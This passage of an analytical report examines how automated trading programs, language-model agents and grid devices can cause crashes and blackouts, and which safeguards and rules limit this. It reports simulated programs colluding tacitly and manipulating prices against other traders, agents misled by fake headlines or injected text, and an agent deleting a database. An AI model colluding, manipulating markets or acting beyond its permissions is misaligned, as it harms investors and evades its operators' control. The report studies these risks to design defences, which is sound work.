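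After that, the program rarely corrects its mistake. It gets new information about staying only when it stays at random, and it makes random choices less often as training continues. By the end, it makes them in fewer than 1% of episodes.

One program's mistake also makes the others more likely to leave. Each departure lowers the payoff for those that stay, and once the other 29 have left, the correct estimate of that payoff is only 1.05. A single default then reduces the estimate to 0.94. The programs therefore learn to leave a sound fund because others leave, even though they don't communicate.

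The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, calls this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. Programs that gave less weight to the latest payoff took longer to start leaving, and the slowest learners hardly left at all during the experiment. A fund also lost far fewer investors when it returned 0.75 after a default instead of nothing. Continued experimenting would correct the programs' estimates, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because experiments cost money.

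Thirty copies of a language model, DeepSeek R1, also faced the same decision, and the test was repeated three times. The copies had no practice rounds and calculated the average payoff from the instructions, so the risk of default made almost no difference to their choices. All of them left weak funds and stayed in strong ones.

At middling strengths, however, the copies disagreed. They stayed if they expected the others to stay, and left if they expected the others to leave, considered both equally likely or prepared for the worst. The copies had identical instructions and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the reasoning. Agents that share a model therefore do not always act together, although Nagaraj and Lee's calculation assumed that they do.

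Giving each copy a slightly different, imprecise measurement of the fund's strength made their reasoning more alike. They all followed the same rule, which was to leave if their own measurement was below a certain level. According to the ECB summary, this leads the models to take the same action, but in the working paper's example 14 stayed and 16 left because their measurements differed.

The results for language models fit those from FRAIL, which deliberately placed its bank in the middle range, where the best choice depends on what others do. *Ex Machina* also found that the same kind of model can be reliable outside that range, although it tested only one model, which made a single decision rather than up to twelve as in FRAIL.

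### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Learning programs can also settle on behaviour that benefits them at other investors' expense. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | $106.67 | $1,111 |
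| Both hold back | 250 | $105.00 | $1,250 |
| One holds back and the other does not | 250 and 375 | $106.25 | $938 and $1,406 |

Two competitors both earn more by holding back than by competing, but each could earn even more by competing while the other holds back. People usually need an agreement to resist doing so.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let Q-learning programs trade in a more elaborate version of this market. The programs could not communicate and remembered only the previous period's price and value, yet they earned more than competing traders would. They did so in one of two ways, depending on how much other people's random orders moved the price.

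When random orders were few, an unexpected price was a sign that one of the programs had traded too much. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits, so each did better by holding back. When random orders were heavy, the programs could not tell from prices whether one of them had traded too much. They still held back because of the hot stove effect. Aggressive trading has more variable results, so a program is more likely to have a run of bad luck with it and give it up permanently. The same flaw cost the fund's investors money, but it was profitable here because all the traders shared it.

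*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the programs did not collude at intermediate levels of random trading. Where they did collude, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of what the traders knew. In the example above, the price of a share worth $110 stops at $105 instead of rising to $106.67.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" implies a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, but the other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

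It is also unclear whether the effect would survive in a market where traders use different software, since all of the programs in the study had the same design and settings. Dou and colleagues say this uniformity helps collusion but is not essential, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. They also argue that no firm would want to switch to a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. This argument is unconvincing because the first firm to switch would profit until the others caught up, like the trader who buys 375 shares.

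In a follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the programs could also plan ahead, and the market included trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The programs learned to buy together until the price was above the share's real value, then sell together while the trend-followers were still buying. Unlike spoofing, this involves only genuine orders.

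Such a scheme is harder to keep up than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each program can gain by selling before the others. If the price never rises much, the programs can do little to punish one that failed to buy. The simulated programs overcame both problems when trend-following was strong. In a real market, trend-followers who kept losing money this way might change their strategy or run out of funds.

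### Language models that ignored the crowd

Some evidence suggests that language models could make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), who both work in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran with 32 financial professionals. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models and averaged the models' decisions over four sessions of eight rounds.

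In the experiment, an asset starts with a price of 50, and news may have changed its value to 0 or 100. Each informed trader receives a private signal of good or bad news, which is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the earlier trades. Herding means buying or selling with the majority regardless of one's own signal.

In one version, there is only a 15% chance of any news. A trader who receives a signal knows there is news and can infer that earlier trades probably contain useful information. The dealer who sets the price does not know there is news and adjusts the price too slowly, so following the crowd can be profitable.

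| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models | Models told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models avoided herding partly by mistake. In one session, most of the earlier trades had been purchases and the price had risen to 62. Claude 3.7 considered what to do with a blue signal, valued the asset at 30 based on the signal alone and decided to sell. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought.

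In the last column, the models received extra guidance on making the best decision, and they herded in almost half of their decisions. Hansen and Lee (2025) treat this guidance as a stand-in for the adjustments that financial firms would probably make before using a model to trade. The calmer behaviour may therefore disappear in the models that firms would use.

The models were also sensitive to colours. They followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the meanings were swapped. With the swapped colours, they traded against both signals in a quarter of decisions. A trading firm could run into the same problem without noticing, because Chinese stock exchanges use red for rising prices.

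These results are compatible with the bank-run results because the tasks differ, and the same model could easily do well in one and badly in the other. In the herding experiment, other people's trades provide information about the asset but do not change its value. In a bank run, every withdrawal weakens the bank, so a depositor who ignores the others can lose money.

Each trader in the herding experiment also had a separate signal, so some could buy while others sold. If every trader had the same signal, those who followed it faithfully would all trade in the same direction.

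### The same headline for every agent

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed three language models a fake headline about a company whose shares they held. All three sold everything. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cut Emulex's value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000.

The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold all its shares in a single order, and the orders arrived at almost the same time. The agents also made a crash worse without a false story. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell increased the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

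The simulation included the trading pause that American exchanges apply to individual large stocks, but the pause never started in the 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other measures prevented both kinds of damage. One froze orders automatically without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other was a fixed loss limit that the model could not override.

Wang and Saxena looked for such controls in 15 designs for language-model trading systems that researchers had published. Seven came with code.

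| Control | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| A way to stop trading without waiting for the model | None of the 15 papers describes one |
| Checking both where a news item came from and whether other sources confirm it | None of the 15 papers describes doing both |
| A stop-loss or position limit outside the model | None of the seven code releases enforces one |
| Isolation of code that the model writes | Two of the seven run it without any |

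Four of the code releases also lacked a component that their documentation describes. In one case, the missing component was the agent meant to manage risk.

These gaps are less alarming because none of the seven releases includes the part that would send orders to an exchange, so a loss limit would have nothing to stop. The danger is that developers will add that part and leave the rest as it is. The most popular design has more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The audit does not show how many developers have added the trading part, or what controls they added with it.

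The audit's broader ratings of each design, such as how well it could recover from a crash, are less reliable than the list of missing controls. A separate assessment by a language model differed from the human experts' assessment on 53% of the individual judgements. When the researchers checked the papers against the code, the ratings matched in 39 of 63 cases.

False messages can cause a surge in electricity demand by misleading people as well as software. In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (2020), Raman and co-authors studied fake notifications that offer households cheaper electricity at peak demand. They surveyed people about whether they would follow such a message and forward it to friends, and simulated the effect on Greater London's power supply. In the simulation, enough people following the message at once could cause blackouts if the grid was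 already heavily loaded. The sender would not need access to the grid or to anyone's appliances. However, people may not do at home what they say they would do in a survey.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

Goldstein argues that experiments with trading algorithms are more trustworthy than experiments with people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas an algorithm does not distinguish a simulated market from a real one. But an algorithm's behaviour depends on the market in which it learns. The fund programs learned from the same 25 levels of strength, repeated over half a million episodes. A real fund manager never gets that much practice under unchanging conditions, and a program that learned from fewer examples might make different mistakes.

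The agents in these simulations were also unusually alike. FRAIL used one model for all the roles in each run, and *Ex Machina* never mixed learning programs with language models. In a real bank run, some depositors would be people who had not read the news, and many others would have little reason to hurry because their deposits were insured. FRAIL does not include deposit insurance, so its results are more relevant to uninsured deposits and crypto funds than to ordinary savings accounts.

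Results for language models can also go out of date quickly. FRAIL used models available in September 2026, but Hansen and Lee's experiments used much older ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Small changes in wording also affect the results. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors from the instructions, fewer copies of the model left. A firm would have to repeat such tests with its own model and instructions, and again after each update.

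The experiments are therefore better at showing that something can happen, and why, than at estimating how often it will. They can also suggest what to look for in real trading records. If learning programs collude as Dou and colleagues describe, they should trade less aggressively when other people's orders are very steady or very erratic than when those orders are somewhere in between. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can check this yet. A regulator could get this data by asking firms which of their trading accounts use learning programs.

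## What the record shows about technical safeguards

The best evidence about a safeguard in a real market or power grid usually comes from a day when it was needed, because researchers cannot rerun the day without the safeguard as they could in a simulation. Other safeguards or luck may also have affected the outcome.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

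The trader then checked a field that normally shows an order's total value, which the software calculates by multiplying the number of units by the unit price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the order:

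| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits block some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Orders fail because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest reach a trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| The algorithm's controls suspend some of these during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The others can still trade until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

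By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. That was 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The algorithm's slow pace probably reduced the loss as much as the limits did. It was designed to spread the sales over the whole day, so it sold about $100 million a minute instead of offering $189 billion at once. This protection was accidental, since such algorithms trade slowly to get a better price.

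### Why the warnings failed

Citigroup's software had *hard limits*, which a trader could not override, and *soft limits*, which produced warnings a trader could dismiss. The order set off 711 messages in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. At two seconds a line, reading them all would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down.

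One soft limit covered this mistake because it applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. But its message could not show the basket's value because the same market data was missing. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, the trader would also have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find the message. A final confirmation window did show the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

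The hard limits took effect whether or not anyone read them, but they applied to each stock separately. The main one blocked any order above $2 billion. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. A hard limit on the total value of the basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the London desk got the same limit, $4 billion, eleven days after the error.

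Even a $4 billion limit would let through a basket 60 times the size of the $58 million one a trader meant to sell. A lower limit would catch smaller mistakes but also block more genuine orders. Citigroup therefore also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and added another limit based on the stock's normal daily trading volume.

Limits can also become too loose. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that with the old threshold it would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

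Human monitoring did not stop the sales either. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. As the market fell, staff on that desk called colleagues and read the news to find out why. A separate monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team using it emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

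### Pausing the whole market

A circuit breaker works after orders have reached the market, so it can respond to selling that no single firm's limits would catch. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 15-minute pauses do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

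These limits replaced higher ones after the 2010 Flash Crash, when the market fell about 9%, short of the 10% then required for a pause. Trading first paused under them in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges reviewed that month's four pauses in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Pause began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
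|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The pauses did not stop prices from falling further, but the market did not reach the 13% limit on any of the four days. All the S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each pause, and prices then moved less from second to second. The working group concluded that the pauses appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

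That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Three of the pauses began within six minutes of the market's opening, which is normally one of the most volatile parts of the day, so prices would probably have steadied later in the morning anyway. The exchanges were also assessing their own rules, with advice from large trading firms and fund managers.

The review gives better evidence on whether the mechanism worked. The mechanism stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time. In the futures market, however, CME staff halted trading by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. They were about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Even a delay this short matters because arbitrageurs link the two markets, as the Flash Crash showed.

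### 1,278 pauses in one day

American exchanges also pause trading in individual shares and funds. They set a price band around each one's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, there were 1,278 trading pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 *exchange-traded products*, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share. These products paused more than three times each on average, while about 80% of exchange-traded products did not pause at all.

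Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, so dealers had no current prices for them. By 9:35 a.m. only 38% of the exchange's S&P 500 companies had started trading. But the late openings cannot fully explain the funds' extreme price swings, because a large fund that holds only Nasdaq shares had them too, although Nasdaq had opened on schedule.

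Late openings also affected the market-wide circuit breaker, according to an SEC staff research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The breaker relied on the official S&P 500 index being up to date, but the index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its main exchange. The index therefore fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The shares in that fund were down 8% at the prices people were paying. With current prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7% limit and the whole market would have paused.

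After many of the pauses, trading in the same fund was paused again. *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* (InvestmentNews) reports one view that five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle. In January 2017 the SEC approved a new reopening procedure that keeps a share or fund paused until its main exchange has reopened it (Federal Register, 2017).

The March 2020 data suggest that a careful reopening after a trading pause helps prevent another. Some exchanges delayed a fund's reopening if the price would have been too far from a reference price. The MWCB Working Group found that funds on these exchanges were less likely to be paused again within 30 minutes than funds on Nasdaq, which had no such rule at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges list different funds.

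### China's breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, trading paused at 1:12 p.m. Prices kept falling after it resumed, and the market closed at 1:33 p.m., according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. On 7 January, trading paused at about 9:42 a.m. Prices reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed, DW reported. The market was open for less than half an hour that day, including the pause.

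The regulator withdrew the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

The limits were low for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. The limits were also only two percentage points apart, so a small further fall after the pause was enough to close the market.

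The United States had once made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997, its circuit breaker paused trading after a 4.5% fall. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and the market closed for the day once they were down about 7%. The exchanges then raised the limits. If the United States had used China's limits in March 2020, the market would have closed early on all four days in the table above. On 18 March, investors could not have traded during the recovery that reduced the day's fall to 5.2%.

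### Whether traders rush to sell before a pause

A circuit breaker could make a crash worse if traders hurry to sell before it halts trading. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Someone who needs cash today has a good reason to sell when prices are down 6% if a 7% fall may close the market for the day. The reason is much weaker if trading will resume in 15 minutes.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. In the market with the breaker, trading increased and prices became much more volatile as they approached the limit, which made a pause more likely. The researchers found support for these predictions in market data. According to MIT Sloan, the breaker in the model also generally lowered the price level.

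Other studies found the opposite pattern. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) reports that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the limit, and that falling prices began to recover. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association whose members have an interest in the result, found that traders held back just before the American trading pauses on four days in March 2020. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices on those days appeared to fall faster as they neared the limit.

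Faster falls near a limit do not prove that the limit caused them, because researchers look at days when prices reached the limit, and prices are more likely to reach it when they are already falling quickly. For comparison, researchers need days when prices fell just as fast with no limit nearby, but such days are rare. A single day when prices stopped short of the limit also proves little about its effect. On 11 March 2020, for example, the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% but did not reach the 7% limit.

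The evidence from China points more consistently to harm. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares that hit their individual price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide limit, though the sample was small.

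The length of the halt may explain part of the disagreement. China's 7% limit closed the market for the day, whereas the American limits that prices have reached since 2012 only pause trading. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which closes the market for the day, because prices have never come near it.

### Spreading out simultaneous actions

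Pausing everyone at once is of little use on a power grid because people need electricity all the time. Engineers can instead make devices act at different times or by different amounts.

Germany's old connection rules required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Disconnecting a few panels helps when the frequency is too high. But by 2011 the installations with this setting could supply far more than 3,000 MW, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's reserves are designed to cover. On a sunny day, a small surplus of power could therefore have disconnected them all at once and caused a shortage too large for the reserves to cover.

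From 2012, grid operators adjusted or replaced the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current, at roughly 300,000 solar installations. Many inverters now reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz the grid frequency rises above 50.2 Hz. Those that could not do so were set to disconnect at different frequencies.

Suppose the panels are producing 10,000 MW:

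| Grid frequency | Output lost with the old setting | Output lost with gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1 Hz | 0 | 0 |
| 50.2 Hz | 10,000 MW | 0 |
| 50.3 Hz | 10,000 MW | 400 MW |
| 50.5 Hz | 10,000 MW | 1,200 MW |

With the new setting, each panel still helps to correct a surplus of power, and the total response grows with the surplus. The refit's success is hard to measure because the grid frequency rarely reaches 50.2 Hz. Its main drawback was that hundreds of thousands of devices had to be changed, when a different rule could have made them safe at installation.

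Since 2022, Britain has required new home and workplace car chargers to wait for a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before responding to a scheduled start. The owner can cancel the delay.

If each of the million chargers described at the start waited a random time of up to 600 seconds, about 1,667 would start each second, adding 11.7 MW of load per second instead of all 7 GW at once.

The frequency at first falls at a rate of

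50 × *P* / (2*E*) hertz per second

where *P* is the shortage of power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning generators. Suppose *E* is 120 gigawatt-seconds and no other equipment responds. Britain starts to disconnect customers automatically at 48.8 Hz.

| | All start together | Random delay of up to ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demand after one second | 7,000 MW | 12 MW |
| Extra demand after one minute | 7,000 MW | 700 MW |
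| Extra demand after ten minutes | 7,000 MW | 7,000 MW |
| Time until frequency reaches 48.8 Hz | 0.8 seconds | 31 seconds |

Batteries and power stations can respond automatically within 31 seconds, and by then they would need to supply only about 370 MW. They would still have to add 700 MW every minute until 00:40, so the grid operator would need to have enough power stations ready.

Random delays do not reduce the demand once all the cars are charging. A car that charges for two hours overlaps with almost every other car, whether it starts at 00:30 or 00:40. Random delays would therefore barely reduce the load on the overloaded German transformer in the study by Hein and colleagues. To relieve it, some of the cars would have to charge hours later, or all of them would have to charge more slowly.

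### Permissions and approval for AI agents

The simplest safeguard is to limit what an AI agent can do. For example, a token that permitted only changes to web addresses would have prevented PocketOS's agent from deleting the database.

A list of forbidden actions is weaker than a list of permitted ones, because whoever writes it has to think of every danger in advance. The gap in Anthropic's instructions that led to the false police tip is an example. However, an agent with a short list of permitted actions can do less, and staff who find it too restrictive may be tempted to grant broader access.

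Another option is to make the agent wait for a person's approval. Reid and colleagues explain that the software around a language model can include such checkpoints, which control how much the agent can do on its own. They also warn that oversight work can pile up faster than people can intervene.

The Citigroup error shows that approval can fail even when the person approving has unlimited time to read the warnings. The trader who made the mistake also approved the order, twice, having just seen a number that seemed to confirm it. A second person might have noticed that $196 billion was absurd. Amazon introduced review by a second person after its Kiro incident.

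Staff approval is likely to work better if requests are rare. Staff who see one request a week, for an action that cannot be undone, have more reason to read it than staff who see hundreds of routine requests a day.

### Testing a command on a copy of the grid

A computer, rather than a person, can check the consequences of an action. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built such a check for AI agents that help run a power grid. The agent cannot control equipment directly. It can only propose one of four commands: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off some customers' demand, or do nothing.

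The software checks that the command is in the right form, then applies it to a digital copy of the grid and calculates where the power would flow. It releases the command only if the copy stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limits, and not too many customers lose power. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits the command would break, and refers the decision to a person or another approved controller.

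Rafy tested the method on a standard model network with 14 connection points and 20 lines. The commands came from a random generator, not a language model. In half of the 1,000 trials, the generator simulated an agent that an attacker had misled with false text. In the other half, it simulated an agent that was not under attack but sometimes made a mistake.

| Safeguard | Unsafe commands released, with attack | Unsafe commands released, without attack |
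|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Check of the command's form | 421 | 40 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 | 40 |
| Test on a copy of the grid | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most for harm without intrusion. The text filter stopped half of the attacks but none of the ordinary mistakes, because the mistakes involved no suspicious text. Checking the form of each command stopped nothing, so limiting an agent to a short list of commands is not enough if a permitted command can be dangerous at the wrong moment.

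The zeros in the last row were almost guaranteed, however. Rafy used the same calculation to decide which commands were unsafe and to block them. The more useful test introduced differences between the copy and the real grid:

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands released when demand was wrong | Unsafe commands released when line limits were too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
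| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the demand figures did less damage than errors in the line limits. Some demand figures were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out, while the errors in the line limits all made the grid look stronger than it was.

The three-line city from the section on mathematical models is an example of this. Suppose the city is using 800 MW and an agent proposes to disconnect the northern line for repairs. The copy calculates that the middle line would carry 533 MW, which is below its limit of 550 MW, and releases the command. If the line can carry only 440 MW, it overloads and trips. The operator could guard against this by having the copy release only commands that keep every line below 80% of its stated limit. But if the stated limit was correct, this margin would block a safe repair.

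The software therefore still depends on accurate measurements of the grid, an accurate map of the lines and correct limits for them, and on the agent having no other way to send commands. It uses the DC power flow calculation described earlier, which cannot predict voltage problems like Spain's. Rafy lists voltage problems, chains of failures and sequences of several commands among the method's limitations.

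Commands from different agents could also be safe separately but dangerous together. If the city uses 600 MW, it can manage without either the northern or the middle line. Suppose one agent proposes to disconnect the northern line at the same moment as another proposes to disconnect the middle line, and the software tests both commands on the same copy. Both pass, and the southern line then has to carry all 600 MW, well above its 450 MW limit. To prevent this, the software would have to test the commands one after the other and update the copy in between. AWS's outage began with a similar problem, when a check was out of date by the time the program acted on it.

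### How much time people have

The check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, while a person takes about a second to react. A real grid would need a much larger calculation, however. In most of the cases described so far, the harder part for people was understanding what was happening.

| Event | Time before it was over | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast price jump | Up to 1.5 seconds | Almost nothing |
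| PocketOS deletion | About nine seconds | Nothing, because nobody was watching |
| Spanish cascade | 27 seconds after the first large trip | Too little, since manual controls were too slow |
| Citigroup's sales | Nearly 14 minutes | The trader noticed after ten minutes and then needed several attempts to cancel |
| Knight Capital's orders | About 45 minutes | Staff stopped them after making the problem worse |

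The Citigroup trader took ten minutes to discover the error, and did so by chance while checking a junior colleague's work on another screen. Faster reflexes would not have shortened that delay. A clear alarm in the first minute would have saved far more time than a faster way to cancel.

When events last only seconds, people have to choose the limits and the automatic response in advance. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 was too short for a committee to deliberate, but CME had already decided when trading should stop.

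### When stopping does harm

Most of these safeguards are designed on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. Blocking an order before it reaches the market usually is safe, but stopping only part of a transaction can be dangerous.

In May 2018, a client moving 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank asked Citigroup to buy and sell them at the day's closing price. The two orders should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit, according to the PRA. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it into smaller orders and sent one for 2 million shares in time for the close, but they did not notice the rejected sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange had applied its limit correctly to each order, but it had no information that the two belonged together.

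Disconnecting equipment can endanger a power grid, as it did in Spain when plants that had been holding the voltage down disconnected. TwinGridShield avoids this by leaving equipment as it is when it blocks a command, but that is a poor choice if the grid is already in an unsafe state.

Suppose the city is using 900 MW and its northern line has tripped, so the middle line is carrying 600 MW, 50 MW above its limit. An agent proposes to cut demand by 50 MW, which would reduce the flow on the middle line to 567 MW. Under Rafy's rule, the software would block the command because the flow would still exceed the limit, and the line would stay at 600 MW until a person or another controller stepped in. The software would allow a 75 MW cut. A better rule for emergencies might allow any command that reduces an overload without creating another.

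Switching off an entire system raises the same difficulty. During the AWS outage, engineers restored healthy servers by turning off a safeguard that kept removing them. At Knight Capital, staff removed new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old fault there too. Before an emergency, operators need to know what each system will do when it stops and which other systems depend on it.

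## Legal duties, supervision and liability

Without legal duties, the owner of an automated system has little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. Most existing duties require each company to control its own systems, and few rules cover what many companies' systems do together.

### Brokers and trading firms

The American market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, makes brokers responsible for the orders they send to an exchange, including their customers' orders. A broker's pre-trade controls must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must run these controls itself, so that customers cannot bypass them. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

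The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, leaves less to a firm's judgement. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market and release it with limits on how much it can trade. They must also test their systems every year with twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months. Several other requirements address failures described earlier:

| RTS 6 requires | Earlier failure |
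|---|---|
| Limits on the price, value and volume of each order | Most of Citigroup's mistaken orders were below its limit |
| A control that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | Knight's server kept filling the same 212 orders |
| Alerts within five seconds | Citigroup's trader noticed the error after ten minutes |
| A way to cancel all waiting orders at once | The trader needed several attempts to cancel |

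RTS 6 already applied to Citigroup in London because Britain had kept the standard when it left the EU. The bank had many of the required controls but had set some too loosely and ignored others. In 2024 the FCA and the PRA fined it a total of £61.6 million, more than it had lost on the trades. When the FCA reviewed other trading firms in 2025, it found that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms.

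Both sets of rules check one firm at a time. Passing a test at twice its own peak traffic does not show a firm what happens when fifty other firms sell in the same minute.

### Traders outside the rules

A person who trades only their own money through an ordinary broker generally needs no licence in the EU, so RTS 6 does not apply to them. They can let an AI agent choose and place the orders without testing it or having a way to stop it. The American rule places no duty on them either, though their broker must still check the orders.

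The broker's check would catch one agent that tried to sell far too much. But suppose 100,000 people run agents built on the same model, and each agent sells $5,000 of shares after reading the same false headline. Together they sell $500 million without any order looking unusual.

The American rule also covers only securities. It would not have applied to the program that sold E-minis in 2010, because E-minis are futures, or to the liquidation software on crypto exchanges such as Hyperliquid.

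### Data centres on the American grid

A 2005 law made NERC's standards legally binding on power generators and transmission companies, but data centres have been treated as ordinary customers. The law covers "all users" of the main grid, and National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) suggests regulators may now be using it for the first time to place reliability duties directly on a class of customers.

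Grid companies knew little about how data centres would respond to a disturbance. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC examined 33,282 MW of operating data-centre demand, and that grid models could not predict the response of 77% of it.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions", including collecting data centres' protection settings, testing new sites before they open and installing fault recorders. The alert went to grid companies, not to data centres. The companies had to acknowledge it and report their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

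One action in the alert is to make sure that an ordinary line fault does not cause a loss of data-centre demand. The alert's definition of such a loss excludes reductions that customers initiate themselves, as happened in northern Virginia in 2024 and again in July 2026. For customer-initiated reductions, the alert only advises transmission companies to work with customers "where possible" on better ride-through, the ability to stay on grid power during a fault.

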